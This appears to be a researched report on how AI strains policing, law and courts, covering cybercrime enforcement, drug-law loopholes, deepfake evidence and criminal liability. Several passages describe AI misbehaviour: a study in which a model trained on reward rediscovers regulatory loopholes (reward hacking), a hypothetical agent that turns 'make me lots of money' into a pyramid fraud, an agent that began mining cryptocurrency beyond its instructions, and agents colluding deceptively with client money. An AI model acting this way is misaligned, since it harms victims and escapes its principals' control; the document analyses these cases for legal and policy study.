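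Governments could expand enforcement further by moving staff to cybercrime. According to The Cyber Helpline's report, less than 1 per cent of police resources go to cybercrime, although technology plays a part in 58 per cent of all crimes. A government that raised the share from 1 to 5 per cent could have five times as many cybercrime investigators without new technology, though fewer police would be left for other crimes.

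Capacity can also recover after a decline. The share of crimes with a direct victim that led to a charge fell from 11.1 per cent in the year to March 2016 to 4.6 per cent in the year to March 2022. By March 2026 it had risen to 7.3 per cent, and in that final year police brought 12.8 per cent more charges even though recorded offences fell by 2 per cent. Fraud charges rose by 49 per cent in the year to March 2025, but police did not improve everywhere. Charges for computer misuse fell by 59 per cent that year, while recorded offences rose by 36 per cent.

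These increases would keep up with slow growth in crime. Scams in which offenders persuade people to hand over money or pay for goods that never arrive increased by 88 per cent between the 2017 and 2025 surveys, according to the ONS, or about 8 per cent a year. A well-funded police service could match that growth for some time, but not the tenfold jump that cheap AI agents might make possible.

### The velocity gap

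Some evidence disappears before anybody can collect it, so more detectives would not solve every problem. If an internet company deletes its records after two weeks and a foreign court takes three weeks to approve a request for them, the request fails however many officers work on the case. Europol describes several causes of this gap in speed between criminals and police, but does not measure it.

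One obstacle is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Because the company carrying the message cannot read it, a court order to that company may produce very little. Another obstacle is the number of countries involved. Offenders pass their traffic through a chain of servers, and every additional country can mean a formal request to another government. Some rent servers from a firm that rents them from a second firm, which rents from a third. When an answer finally arrives, it may be incomplete or give only the name of the next company to ask.

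Some groups now buy their own hardware, so a court has no hosting company to serve with an order. They can also move stolen cryptocurrency from one network to another almost instantly. Criminals set up fake bank websites, collect passwords and abandon the sites before the authorities block them. Europol blames the lack of automatic ways to report such sites and slow legal cooperation between countries.

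AI agents could widen the gap by doing more of this work without waiting for a person. Europol's main proposals are better AI for police, common rules on how long companies must keep data, and more lawful access to that data. Common retention rules would probably help, since some cases fail only because a company has deleted the records. But Europol is a police agency asking for more police access. A long-lasting store of everyone's communications records would also carry many of the same risks as a store of number-plate scans. Faster handling of requests that courts already allow would do less harm to privacy, but it would not help with encrypted messages.

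### Synthetic images of child abuse

AI also creates work for investigators who look for abused children. When they find a new image of abuse, they try to identify the child and get them to safety. Europol says AI tools have multiplied the volume of abuse images online and made both children and offenders harder to identify. Some images are fully synthetic, while others are pictures of real children that offenders have altered with AI.

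Suppose a team can examine 1,000 images a day, and ten of every 1,000 show a child whom police have not yet found. If offenders add nine synthetic images for every real one and the team cannot tell them apart, it will find one child a day instead of ten. These numbers are invented, and Europol does not say how many hours its investigators lose this way. Software that recognises synthetic images would reduce the burden, but police could not ignore everything it flagged, because an altered picture may be the only trace of a real child in danger.

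The same investigators face other growing demands. The US national centre for missing and exploited children received 23,593 reports of financial sexual extortion in the first half of 2025, up from 13,842 a year earlier. AI may not have caused the increase.

Police have had some success against people who make and sell synthetic images. A Danish investigation into a subscription service with customers in 29 countries led to the arrest of its operator in 2024, and police from 19 countries helped pursue its users. By the end of 2025 they had identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests.

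Kidflix, a much larger service for videos of real abuse, had more than 1.8 million registered users when police closed it in 2025. Investigators from over 35 countries identified about 1,400 suspects, arrested 79 and protected 39 children. Many of the accounts may have been duplicates, since registering took only a username and a password. Even so, police probably identified only a small fraction of the site's users, though the operation was clearly worthwhile for the 39 children.

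### What takedowns achieve

Police can interrupt thousands of crimes with one successful operation by attacking the services that criminals share. But such services often come back. After police closed Archetyp Market, for example, the new marketplace BlackOps grew within months to more than three times Archetyp's number of listings.

The operation still seems to have made the trade less stable. Two other large markets, Abacus and MGM Grand, shut down soon afterwards, and Europol thinks their operators may have chosen to leave with their customers' money rather than wait for the police. Criminal markets now close sooner on average, so they have less time to build up loyal customers, and users trust them less. Buyers who expect to lose their deposits may buy less, though the growth of BlackOps suggests that many still take the risk.

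An international operation disrupted LockBit, one of the largest ransomware groups, in 2024. LockBit tried several times to recover in 2025, but then its internal data leaked, and its number of victims fell sharply. Police also arrested four Russians over the Phobos and 8Base ransomware and used what they learned to warn more than 400 companies of current or imminent attacks. Phobos and 8Base both became less active.

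Other ransomware groups took their place. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and says that attacks increased steadily. Groups can rebuild from leaked copies of their rivals' code, which AI tools now help them piece together. If AI cuts the time needed to rebuild a criminal service from six months to two weeks, each takedown would disrupt the service for much less time, but the international cooperation behind it would take just as long.

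The pro-Russian network NoName057(16) resumed its attacks particularly quickly after a 19-country operation disrupted more than 100 of its servers in July 2025. The group floods websites with traffic until they stop working, and before the operation it had been attacking about 73 targets a day. Courts issued nine arrest warrants, but police could carry out only two, and the core members were in Russia.

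Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without these operations, so a rising total does not prove they failed. LockBit's decline is good evidence that police can ruin a criminal business whose customers depend on its reputation. NoName's recovery suggests that seizing servers achieves much less when the organisers are out of reach and do not need to make a profit. AI agents that run on rented or stolen computers may be more like NoName.

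### Freezing money and warning victims

The FBI also tries to stop losses while a fraud is still in progress. When a team at IC3 receives a suitable complaint, it immediately asks banks to freeze the money. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases. Offenders had tried to steal $1.16 billion in these cases, and banks froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. That is far more than most victims could expect to recover through a trial. But the team acted on only about one complaint in 260, and the frozen money equalled about 3 per cent of all reported losses.

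Freezing one account can protect later victims. In March 2025 an elderly property buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the team had the account frozen. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account from the earlier case and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the payment.

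Fraudsters can respond by spreading the money more widely. When they take over a victim's account, they may make 50 or more transfers at once to accounts at several banks. Staff who phone banks one at a time will struggle to keep up, so a larger service would need banks to exchange warnings automatically. Some national anti-scam schemes already aim to do this.

Operation Level Up intervenes even earlier. Since January 2024 the FBI and the US Secret Service have looked for people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams and told them what is happening. In 2025 they contacted 3,780 victims, 78 per cent of whom had not known they were being scammed. One was about to withdraw $750,000 from his pension savings, and another was going to sell her house and invest $500,000. Agents referred 38 people to a specialist because of a risk of suicide.

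The FBI estimates that these warnings saved victims about $226 million in 2025, or nearly $60,000 each. Nobody can directly check what the victims would otherwise have lost, but even if the true figure is half as large, the operation looks like a very good use of an agent's time. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to these scams that year, so the operation has a lot of room to grow. AI could help more with warnings than it does with prosecutions, because software can search for likely victims and a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken arrest.

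Warnings leave the offender free to try someone else, so they work best alongside arrests. The FBI says its work with Indian police led to about 175 arrests in 2025. That year, IC3 received more than 80,000 complaints about the two types of fraud that illegal call centres commit most often, or about 460 for each arrest. Since one call centre can defraud hundreds of people, those arrests may have prevented far more crime than one would expect from their number.

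A fall in completed frauds would not always be good news. Kleiman describes a city that closes its parks at midnight to prevent muggings. Hardly anyone is mugged there afterwards, but only because people have lost the use of the parks. He argues that police should try to reduce the danger people would face if they took no special precautions. If synthetic voices became so common that people stopped answering calls from strangers, telephone fraud might fall, but patients would also miss calls from hospitals.

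## Can law reach acts nobody foresaw?

More investigators and faster warnings help only when the law already forbids what an offender is doing. If it does not, the legality principle (*nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without law") protects the offender. A new statute will apply only to people who do the same thing later.

The principle restricts only punishment, so a civil court can still make a careless company pay for a type of accident that has never happened before. It also does not require legislators to have imagined the offender's exact method. A law against murder, for example, covers weapons invented after it was written. Whether a new method protects an offender therefore depends largely on how broadly the legislature worded the offence.

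### The ILOVEYOU worm

On 4 May 2000, people in Hong Kong began to receive emails with the subject line "I LOVE YOU" and an attachment that looked like a love letter. Opening it started a program that overwrote files, looked for passwords and sent copies of itself to everyone in the victim's address book. The worm infected 45 million machines, according to the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila*, and the British Parliament shut down its email for several hours. Sosa's *Country Report on Cybercrime*, written when he headed the Philippine police division for transnational crime, gives damage estimates of between $5.5 billion and $10 billion.

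Within days, internet companies traced the worm to a telephone line in the Manila flat of Onel de Guzman, a computing student, and agents raided the flat on 8 May. His lecturers had noticed that the worm resembled his rejected thesis proposal for a program to steal internet passwords. On 11 May a reporter asked de Guzman whether he might have released the worm by accident, and he said it was possible.

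Finding an offence to charge him with took much longer. The Philippines had no law against computer crime, so investigators tried a 1998 law on the fraudulent use of credit cards, passwords and other "access devices", which carried up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules* reports that a senior government lawyer, Elmer Bautista, said the law did not apply because it did not mention hacking and because hackers intend to destroy files, not to defraud anyone. The investigators filed charges anyway and added one of theft. In August the justice department dismissed them all. It agreed with Bautista about the 1998 law and found too little evidence of theft, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*.

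By then the Philippines had a law that made it a crime to introduce computer viruses, the Electronic Commerce Act (PNL Law's *Final Provisions (Part V)*), but it was signed in June and prosecutors could not apply it to something done in May. Investigators asked the department to revive the old charges (The Irish Times' *New attempt to jail love bug man*). A year after the outbreak they were still trying to hold de Guzman to account (The Philippine Star's *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect*, 2001), but no court ever convicted him or anyone else.

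Some twenty years later, de Guzman admitted that he had written the worm to steal passwords because he could not afford internet access. Bautista had misjudged his motive. Using stolen passwords to get a service for free is close to what the 1998 law prohibited, so a broader reading of the law might have covered part of what he did. Prosecutors would still have needed proof, and the agents who raided the flat found no computer. De Guzman says his mother had hidden his equipment.

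The worm was also largely foreseeable, since a similar program called Melissa had infected about a million machines the year before. In the Voice of America report *Philippines / Cyber Law*, Cutler (2000) says that the Electronic Commerce Act had been before the Philippine Congress for four years, partly because legislators did not understand it. They passed it about a month after the worm. The case is better evidence of slow lawmaking than of a limit on what lawmakers can foresee. The Act was still narrow, and Sosa complains that it did not cover online fraud. The first conviction for hacking came only in 2005, when a man who had broken into government websites pleaded guilty and received probation.

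### Rules and standards

A legislature can try to avoid such gaps by writing broader laws. "Do not drive above 30 miles an hour" is a rule, because it settles in advance what drivers may do. "Do not drive dangerously" is a standard, which a court has to interpret after the event. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to settle the details beforehand. Standards usually take more work to use, because everyone who wants to obey them and every judge who applies them has to work out what they mean. People are also more likely to do what the law intends when they can easily find out what a rule requires.

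Suppose a rule costs £1 million to write and £1,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs £100,000 to write and £10,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 100 cases. But if harm takes many forms and each needs its own rule, writing costs rise and it takes more cases for the rules to be cheaper than the standard.

| 10,000 cases | Cost with rules | Cost with one standard |
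|---|---|---|
| All of one form | £11 million | £100.1 million |
| 1,000 forms with ten cases each | £1.01 billion | £100.1 million |

Rules work better for large numbers of similar cases, while standards work better when cases vary widely. AI can increase both the number of similar cases and the variety of cases at the same time. The standard is much cheaper in the second row, but somebody still has to make 10,000 careful judgements, and the courts are already short of time.

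Standards are also riskier in criminal law than elsewhere. A ban on "harmful use of AI" would cover almost any new danger, but nobody could tell in advance what it prohibited, and an official could use it against a critic. American courts can strike down a criminal statute for being too vague. Tax law can use standards more freely. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets a court cancel the tax savings from an artificial scheme even if the scheme followed every specific rule. The taxpayer then owes the tax but does not necessarily go to prison.

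### Designer drugs

Drug dealers have spent years looking for gaps in the law. Many drug laws list banned substances by name, so a chemist can slightly alter a molecule, keep most of its effect and sell the result until the legislature bans that too. Officials call these products new psychoactive substances (NPS). Governments had identified close to 1,500 of them by 2025, more than four times the number of substances under international control, according to *Identified NPS*, a set of figures from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime.

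The number of new psychoactive substances (NPS) appearing each year varies. It hit a ten-year low in 2022, according to UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025). The latest count for 2024 is 118, and a more recent UNODC tally gives 110 for 2025/6. The number on sale at one time, including older substances, rose from 582 in 2023 to a record 755 in 2024.

Some governments now ban whole chemical families, including members that nobody has made yet. China, a major source of synthetic cannabinoids, banned them as a family in July 2021. These drugs imitate the effects of cannabis and are often far stronger. After the ban, supplies to Europe fell and two of the most common compounds became much harder to find, according to the European Union Drugs Agency's *European Drug Report 2026*. But there are signs that production of these compounds has moved to Europe. In 2024 Dutch authorities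 seized over 107 kilograms of one of them as powder, along with 130 litres of liquid.

Sellers also turned to a different family of compounds. In 2022 a chemically modified cannabis compound called HHC appeared in Europe as a legal alternative to cannabis. By the end of 2025 laboratories had found 40 such semi-synthetic compounds. When HHC came under international control that December, shops already had replacements, including HHC-P.

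The changes are more dangerous with opioids. Since 2019, a family called nitazenes has largely replaced fentanyl derivatives in Europe. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and early evidence suggests this may substantially reduce the European supply. EUDA expects another family, the orphines, could fill the gap. European countries linked orphines to 18 deaths between June 2024 and January 2026. Some orphines were on sale before the Chinese ban, but the ban gives dealers another reason to switch to them.

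EUDA credits these controls with reducing the number of new substances that appear each year. Europe reported 50 in 2025. But the quantity of new substances that authorities reported rose from 41 tonnes in 2023 to about 55 tonnes in 2024, a record for the fifth year in a row. Five substances made up almost 90 per cent of the 2024 total. Class bans seem to limit the variety of new drugs better than they limit the amount sold.

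Britain went further with its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which defines what it bans by the effect on the mind instead of by chemistry. A dealer cannot avoid the ban by selling a new molecule, because the law covers any drug that people would buy for its effect on the mind. The Home Office reviewed the law in its *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018). According to The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?*, 31 specialist shops closed and another 332 stopped selling the drugs. UNODC reports that use also fell considerably among adults, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs.

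Street dealers took over some of the trade, selling stronger products at higher prices (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of ‘legal highs’ move to streets following head shop closures*). Homeless people and prisoners continued to use synthetic cannabinoids heavily. Deaths from new substances halved from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but the Office for National Statistics counted 125 in 2018. So the Act largely removed the legal gap and the shops that depended on it, but its wording mattered less to dealers who were willing to break the law anyway.

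### Training an AI model on real regulations

AI could make legal gaps much easier to find. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model would find loopholes if it was simply trained to score well under a set of rules. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Models sometimes learn to earn the reward without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. A regulation can fail in the same way if people follow its wording but defeat its purpose.

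The researchers built 72 simulated settings. Of these, 32 used real regulations, on subjects such as drug patents, bankruptcy and share trading by company insiders, with loopholes that institutions had later closed. The researchers removed the corrections and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 settings contained loopholes that the researchers had planted, and the last 20 moved those same loopholes to invented worlds.

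The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. It was given the regulation, the scoring system and a list of loopholes already closed, but nobody told it to look for loopholes. It then wrote plans in ordinary language, and a second model worked out which actions each plan involved, what those actions would lead to and how many points they would earn.

A plan that broke a listed restriction earned no reward. Any other plan earned *R* = *η* + *q*, where *η* was 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it did not, and *q* ranged from 0 to 1 according to the plan's rank among the valid plans in its batch. If the best score so far is 100, a plan that would score 200 but breaks a restriction earns 0. In the same batch, a plan that scores 90 and ranks last among the valid plans earns 0.5, and one that scores 120 and ranks first earns 2, so training makes plans like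 it more likely.

After each round, the system wrote a new restriction, or patch, to close every loophole the model had just used. The model still earned a bonus for beating the record, so the training strongly favoured looking for another loophole. This makes the absence of instructions less surprising than it sounds.

The trained model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the known loopholes in the 32 real regulations, and about 91 per cent of the strategies it found matched a known loophole. In the airline-ticket setting, where the model earned points for travelling cheaply, one plan matched nine of the ten corrections on the answer key. The plan was to buy a ticket to a place beyond the real destination, if that was cheaper, and leave the airport at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage and keeping the booking off any frequent-flyer account.

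The headline figure is hard to interpret because travellers have shared these tricks for years. The researchers collected the loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, and the model had probably seen similar text before the experiment began. When they asked the untrained model for the same number of plans in a single pass, it found 53.75 per cent of the loopholes, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. In the invented worlds the untrained model did better than the trained one, with 60.6 per cent against 52.1. The experiment is good evidence that even a small model can recognise many loopholes, but much weaker evidence that this kind of training makes it good at finding them.

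The results after each patch are more worrying. In five settings the researchers continued training for 100 rounds instead of 10. The best scores usually came early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Many patches banned one version of a trick without changing what made it work, so the model's later plans often used the same trick in wording that complied more closely with the patches. Making the penalties 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found.

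The patches for the drug-patent setting partly followed real history. The first closed a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, the next ones limited deals that the US Supreme Court opened to challenge in 2013, and later ones resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. This suggests that regulators could use such a system to test draft laws. Liu and colleagues recommend this, provided human experts check the results.

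The researchers present the study as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage. The simulation could overstate the threat because it had no judge who could reject a clever plan on the grounds that it defeated the law's purpose. It could also understate the threat because its patches arrived after every round, while the Philippine Congress took four years to pass one bill. The researchers tested only small open-weight models, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Those models may find subtler loopholes, but this experiment cannot show how many.

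### Who gains from a faster search

A state has important advantages in this contest because it decides what counts as winning. It can change the rules, choose which court hears a dispute and require people to report new schemes. It can also ban an activity except under licence, so that anyone with a new idea has to get permission before trying it. It largely controls the timetable too, so officials could spend six months privately testing a draft law with the strongest AI models before publishing it.

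Once a government publishes a law, anyone can search it for gaps, while officials may know little about what companies are doing in private. Companies also tend to adopt new tools faster than governments do. Regulators have to close every serious gap, because a company can get around the law through any one of them. Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, compares tax lawyers to hackers who search software for flaws, and notes that governments correct tax law far more slowly than software companies fix their programs.

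Cheap legal advice would also bring in people who never looked for loopholes before. Some laws work tolerably well today only because avoiding them costs more than it saves. A small business won't pay a lawyer £20,000 to design a scheme that saves it £5,000 in tax, but thousands of businesses might use the scheme if an AI model could design it for £50.

Testing a draft law with AI helps most if the state's model is better than everyone else's. If a rule has 20 gaps and the regulator's model finds 61 per cent of them, about eight remain. A company with the same model may also have trouble finding those eight, but one with a better model might find one quickly. Laws often stay in force for years, while AI improves within months, so even if officials test a rule with the best model available, better ones will soon exist. Regulators would have to keep testing their rules after publishing them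 and have a way to correct them quickly.

American controls on exporting AI chips to China show how regulators and companies respond to each other when people search for loopholes. In 2022 the US government restricted chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made two chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800, for Chinese customers. The government tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to meet them, and in 2025 the government required a licence for that chip too. Chinese firms could also rent computing power from data centres in Indonesia without importing any chips.

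Buyers can get around restrictions even more easily by changing who owns a company. When officials extended restrictions to firms at least half owned by a blacklisted company, some buyers used shell companies in which the blacklisted company held 49.9 per cent. Officials responded by telling exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign, which in effect added a standard to a rule. It is harder for buyers to stay just below a "significant" stake than just below 50 per cent, but honest exporters cannot tell exactly where the limit is either.

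The state's power to set the terms clearly mattered, because even when Nvidia stayed just inside the controls, it had to sell China weaker chips than it could have made. A licence requirement also makes it pointless to design a chip just below a published limit. But the government made little use of its control over the timetable. It mostly reacted to what companies had already done, and each correction took a year or more. AI would probably speed up the search for loopholes on paper, such as new ownership structures, more than it would speed up chip design and manufacturing.

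### New methods and new kinds of harm

Much AI-enabled crime is existing crime committed by a new method. The law defines murder by the death and the killer's state of mind, so someone who deliberately kills with a hacked insulin pump or a poison designed by AI commits the same crime as someone who uses a knife. Fraud laws are often similarly broad. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers dishonest false representations, such as using a cloned voice to trick a bank customer, and applies even if the criminal deceives a machine. The Biological Weapons Convention covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it still applies if a state uses AI to design them.

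Broad wording works less well when the harm itself is new. In 2000 Philippine law protected money and property, but it had no offence that clearly covered damage to data. Pricing agents that keep prices high on their own could expose a similar gap today, because laws against price-fixing often depend on proof of an agreement. Murder and fraud raise a separate problem because they usually require intent, and an AI agent may do harm that no person intended.

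The gap is most serious for those who want to stop catastrophic attacks before they happen. A murder law doesn't need to specify a method, because the court tries the case after someone has died. Police who want to intervene earlier can use laws against attempts and conspiracies, but they need evidence of what somebody plans to do. Without it, they need an offence that covers the dangerous equipment or activity itself, which is as hard to write for an unforeseen threat as a licensing rule. If someone orders ordinary laboratory supplies for a weapon that nobody has thought of, police may be unable to prove any offence until very late.

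## Can courts establish the facts and find someone responsible?

Even when an act is clearly illegal, a court needs time to hear the case, evidence it can trust and a defendant the law can hold responsible. Generative AI already takes up some courts' time, and it makes recordings easier to fake and to dispute. AI agents create a harder problem, because an agent can do something that looks like a crime even though no person is guilty of one.

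### Lawsuits that cost almost nothing to write

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories because AI had pushed submissions to about five times their usual number. Shah and Levy (2026) point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that American federal courts cannot refuse cases, and that only Congress can give them more judges.

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving someone without a lawyer was roughly 11 per cent for about two decades, but reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before the 2023 financial year to 41,490, and nearly all the increase came from plaintiffs. Growth was strongest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of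 what happened. There was little growth in patent and securities cases, which need years of expertise. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted 49 per cent more employment suits without a lawyer in 2025.

AI probably explains part of this rise. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-written text in 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million filings, checked writing style for signs of AI in the two categories where self-representation had grown most. It flagged 13.9 per cent of the complaints written without a standard form. If the number of plaintiffs with lawyers stayed level, more than a third of the self-represented plaintiffs since generative AI arrived are additional,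 so detectable AI text accounts for less than half of the increase. The other additional plaintiffs may have used AI for advice and written the complaint themselves, or had reasons to sue unrelated to AI.

The new cases also create more work. By mid-2025 a case without a lawyer produced an average of 23.3 entries on the court's record, such as motions and orders, in its first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before generative AI. The number of cases grew too, so the total number of entries for each court rose by 158 per cent. The share of these cases that finish within 180 days has hardly changed, so the figures do not yet support the claim by some federal judges that the trend is an "existential threat" to the judiciary, reported in ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*.

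A polished complaint can take longer to reject than an obviously hopeless one. In University of Minnesota Law School's *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), a contributor who had worked for a defence firm described filings that looked increasingly professional "while remaining legally unsound". *The New Pro Se* found no improvement in how often people without lawyers win, and courts dismissed a larger share of the complaints it flagged than of other complaints. But some of these plaintiffs have good claims that they could not have brought before. One of them, Zhong, who speaks English as a second language, called AI "a game changer" in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

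Courts could receive more claims than they can handle if AI makes weak ones much less expensive to prepare. Suppose a claim has a 3 per cent chance of winning $20,000, so it is worth $600 on average. Few people would spend two weeks preparing it. If AI can write it in an hour, the main cost is the $405 federal filing fee, and the claim becomes worth bringing. The defendant might have to spend $15,000 on lawyers to defeat it and may prefer to pay the plaintiff $3,000 to drop it, which would make bringing other weak claims more attractive.

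If a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 1,200, its backlog grows by 200 a year. After five years, a new case waits a year before a judge turns to it. The federal filing fee gives some protection, because someone who used an AI agent to file 10,000 claims would owe about $4 million. But courts can waive fees for people who cannot afford them, and state courts typically charge about half as much. State courts also have simpler rules and handle over 90 per cent of American civil cases, so Shah and Levy expect filings to increase more there.

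Criminal courts can be overloaded even without AI-enabled crime. The Crown Court in England and Wales, which tries serious crimes, had more than 78,000 open cases in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice. If fraud victims were as likely as other victims to see someone charged, there would be roughly that many fraud cases every year, although magistrates would deal with some.

### Recordings that may be fake, and real ones that people deny

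Before a jury in an American federal court can hear a recording, the party offering it must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. A witness who knows the speaker can provide that evidence by identifying the voice. This test was sensible when convincing imitations were rare, but a witness may now honestly mistake a voice cloned by software for the speaker's own.

In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video that appeared to show a witness giving evidence. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice and repeated facial expressions, concluded that the video was a deepfake and threw out the case in September 2025. The fake was poor, and nobody knows how many better ones courts have accepted, because undetected forgeries are not counted.

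People can sometimes forge convincing evidence without advanced AI. In a British custody dispute that became public in 2020, a mother used ordinary software and online tutorials to alter a recording so that the father seemed to threaten her. His lawyers exposed the forgery by examining the file's metadata, the technical information stored with a recording. A parent without a lawyer might not have known to ask for the file.

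The possibility of forgery also helps people deny real recordings, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". Walter Huang's family sued Tesla over his death in a crash and wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the safety of the company's driver-assistance system. Tesla's lawyers replied that they could not confirm the recordings were authentic, because Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called that argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

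Courts have coped reasonably well when a party claims, without evidence, that a recording is fake. A jury convicted Guy Reffitt over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol even though his lawyer suggested that some of the evidence was fake. But a criminal defendant needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, so this tactic will become more useful as jurors grow used to convincing fakes. Experts can often determine whether a recording is genuine, provided someone can pay them.

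American rule-makers are considering two changes. One is a proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for public comment in August 2025. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output as evidence without an expert to explain it. Before admitting it, the judge would have to find that the output rests on enough data and on reliable methods, properly applied, as judges already do for expert testimony. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Under the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

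Rule 707 would matter in trials about AI agents because a prosecutor who wanted to show a jury an AI reconstruction of a break-in, like the one Hugging Face made, would have to prove that the method worked. The rule would not help much with forgeries, because it covers whether a machine's analysis is reliable, not whether somebody lied about where a recording came from.

The rules committee drafted an addition to Rule 901, which covers authentication, to deal with forgeries. A party who called a recording fake would first have to offer enough evidence for a court to find that AI had fabricated it, so a bare denial like Tesla's would not be enough. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. The committee kept this draft in reserve when it published Rule 707, partly because few deepfakes had reached the courts. The draft seems to divide the burden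 sensibly, but a poor litigant who faces a good forgery may be unable to afford the first step.

In cases involving AI agents, the most useful evidence may be the user's instructions. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that a judge made OpenAI preserve chat records during a copyright lawsuit, and similar records could show what a user wanted an agent to do. Courts can use such records when a company keeps them, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home can delete or rewrite the only copy.

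### A fraud that nobody intended

In Krook's main example, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, which pays its early members with money from later ones. It uses a freelance website to hire people to register a company and organise meetings, and none of them knows the whole plan. A few weeks later the user comes back and is shocked to find a fraud with real victims. Suppose the agent also advertised profits that it knew the scheme could not deliver.

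The parts of this story have already happened separately. A website called RentAHuman lets agents hire people for physical tasks, such as meeting a man named David outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Some of its users call the site a scam, so it is weak evidence of a working market. During training, one of Alibaba's agents went beyond its instructions and began to mine cryptocurrency. Krook does not cite a real fraud in which an agent both hired people and exceeded its instructions.

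Most serious crimes require both a criminal act and a guilty mind, such as an intention to cheat someone. In this example, different parties carry out parts of the act, and perhaps none of them has a guilty mind.

| Party | What they did | Guilty mind | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Gave a vague but lawful instruction | None, if he neither wanted nor suspected fraud | None at first |
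| AI agent | Planned and ran the fraud | None that the law recognises | None, because it is not a legal person |
| Developer | Built and supplied the agent | None, unless it recklessly ignored a known danger | Unlikely |
| Hired helpers | Registered the company and ran meetings | Depends on what they knew | Only for those who knew or chose not to ask |

A user who asked an AI agent to commit fraud would be easy to convict. The case is harder if he asked for a small crime and the agent committed a larger one. Krook suggests that he would be liable if he foresaw the larger crime as a possible result, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in R v Jogee in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence that someone intended to help, so the gap in liability is somewhat wider than Krook's account implies.

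The gap in liability narrows again once the user discovers the fraud. In R v Miller (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his arson conviction because he had created the danger and then did nothing about it. A user who discovers the fraud and leaves the agent running is in a similar position, although a court would have to stretch a case about fire to cover him. If he also starts giving the agent instructions, he is committing ordinary fraud.

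Under the "innocent agent" doctrine, responsibility for a crime falls on whoever used an unwitting helper to commit it, rather than on the helper. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, because she did not know the apple was poisoned. In Krook's example, the doctrine would make an AI system responsible, and no court can convict an AI system.

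If the user is anonymous, the helpers may be the only people the police can find. Krook warns that investigators would then have a strong incentive to hold them responsible. Some helpers may be guilty because they suspected a crime and avoided asking questions. Others would have had no reason for suspicion, like someone who bought a backpack for a stranger without knowing it would be used for a bomb.

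The developer can say that it did not foresee the fraud, or that a user defeated its safeguards. Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, may not help either. It makes a large organisation liable when an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit. An AI agent is not a person, so if no human committed a fraud, the company may have had no fraud in law to prevent. Krook prefers an approach from Australia, where judges have found that a company's systems can reveal its state of mind. A developer that released an agent with little testing could then count as reckless even if no single employee was.

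Krook considers four parties in each of five situations and finds someone clearly liable in only one of the 20 outcomes. That count overstates the gap, because five of the outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which present law cannot convict, and a victim needs only one guilty party. The real gap is the case in which the user meant no harm, the helpers knew nothing and the developer took reasonable care.

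Campedelli also thinks responsibility is spread most thinly when harm emerges from agents that nobody designed to cause it. He imagines a group of AI financial assistants that, by interacting, discover a deceptive way to use clients' money. Investigators cannot easily see what happens inside each agent or how the agents affect each other, and a court would struggle to find any single decision that amounted to the fraud.

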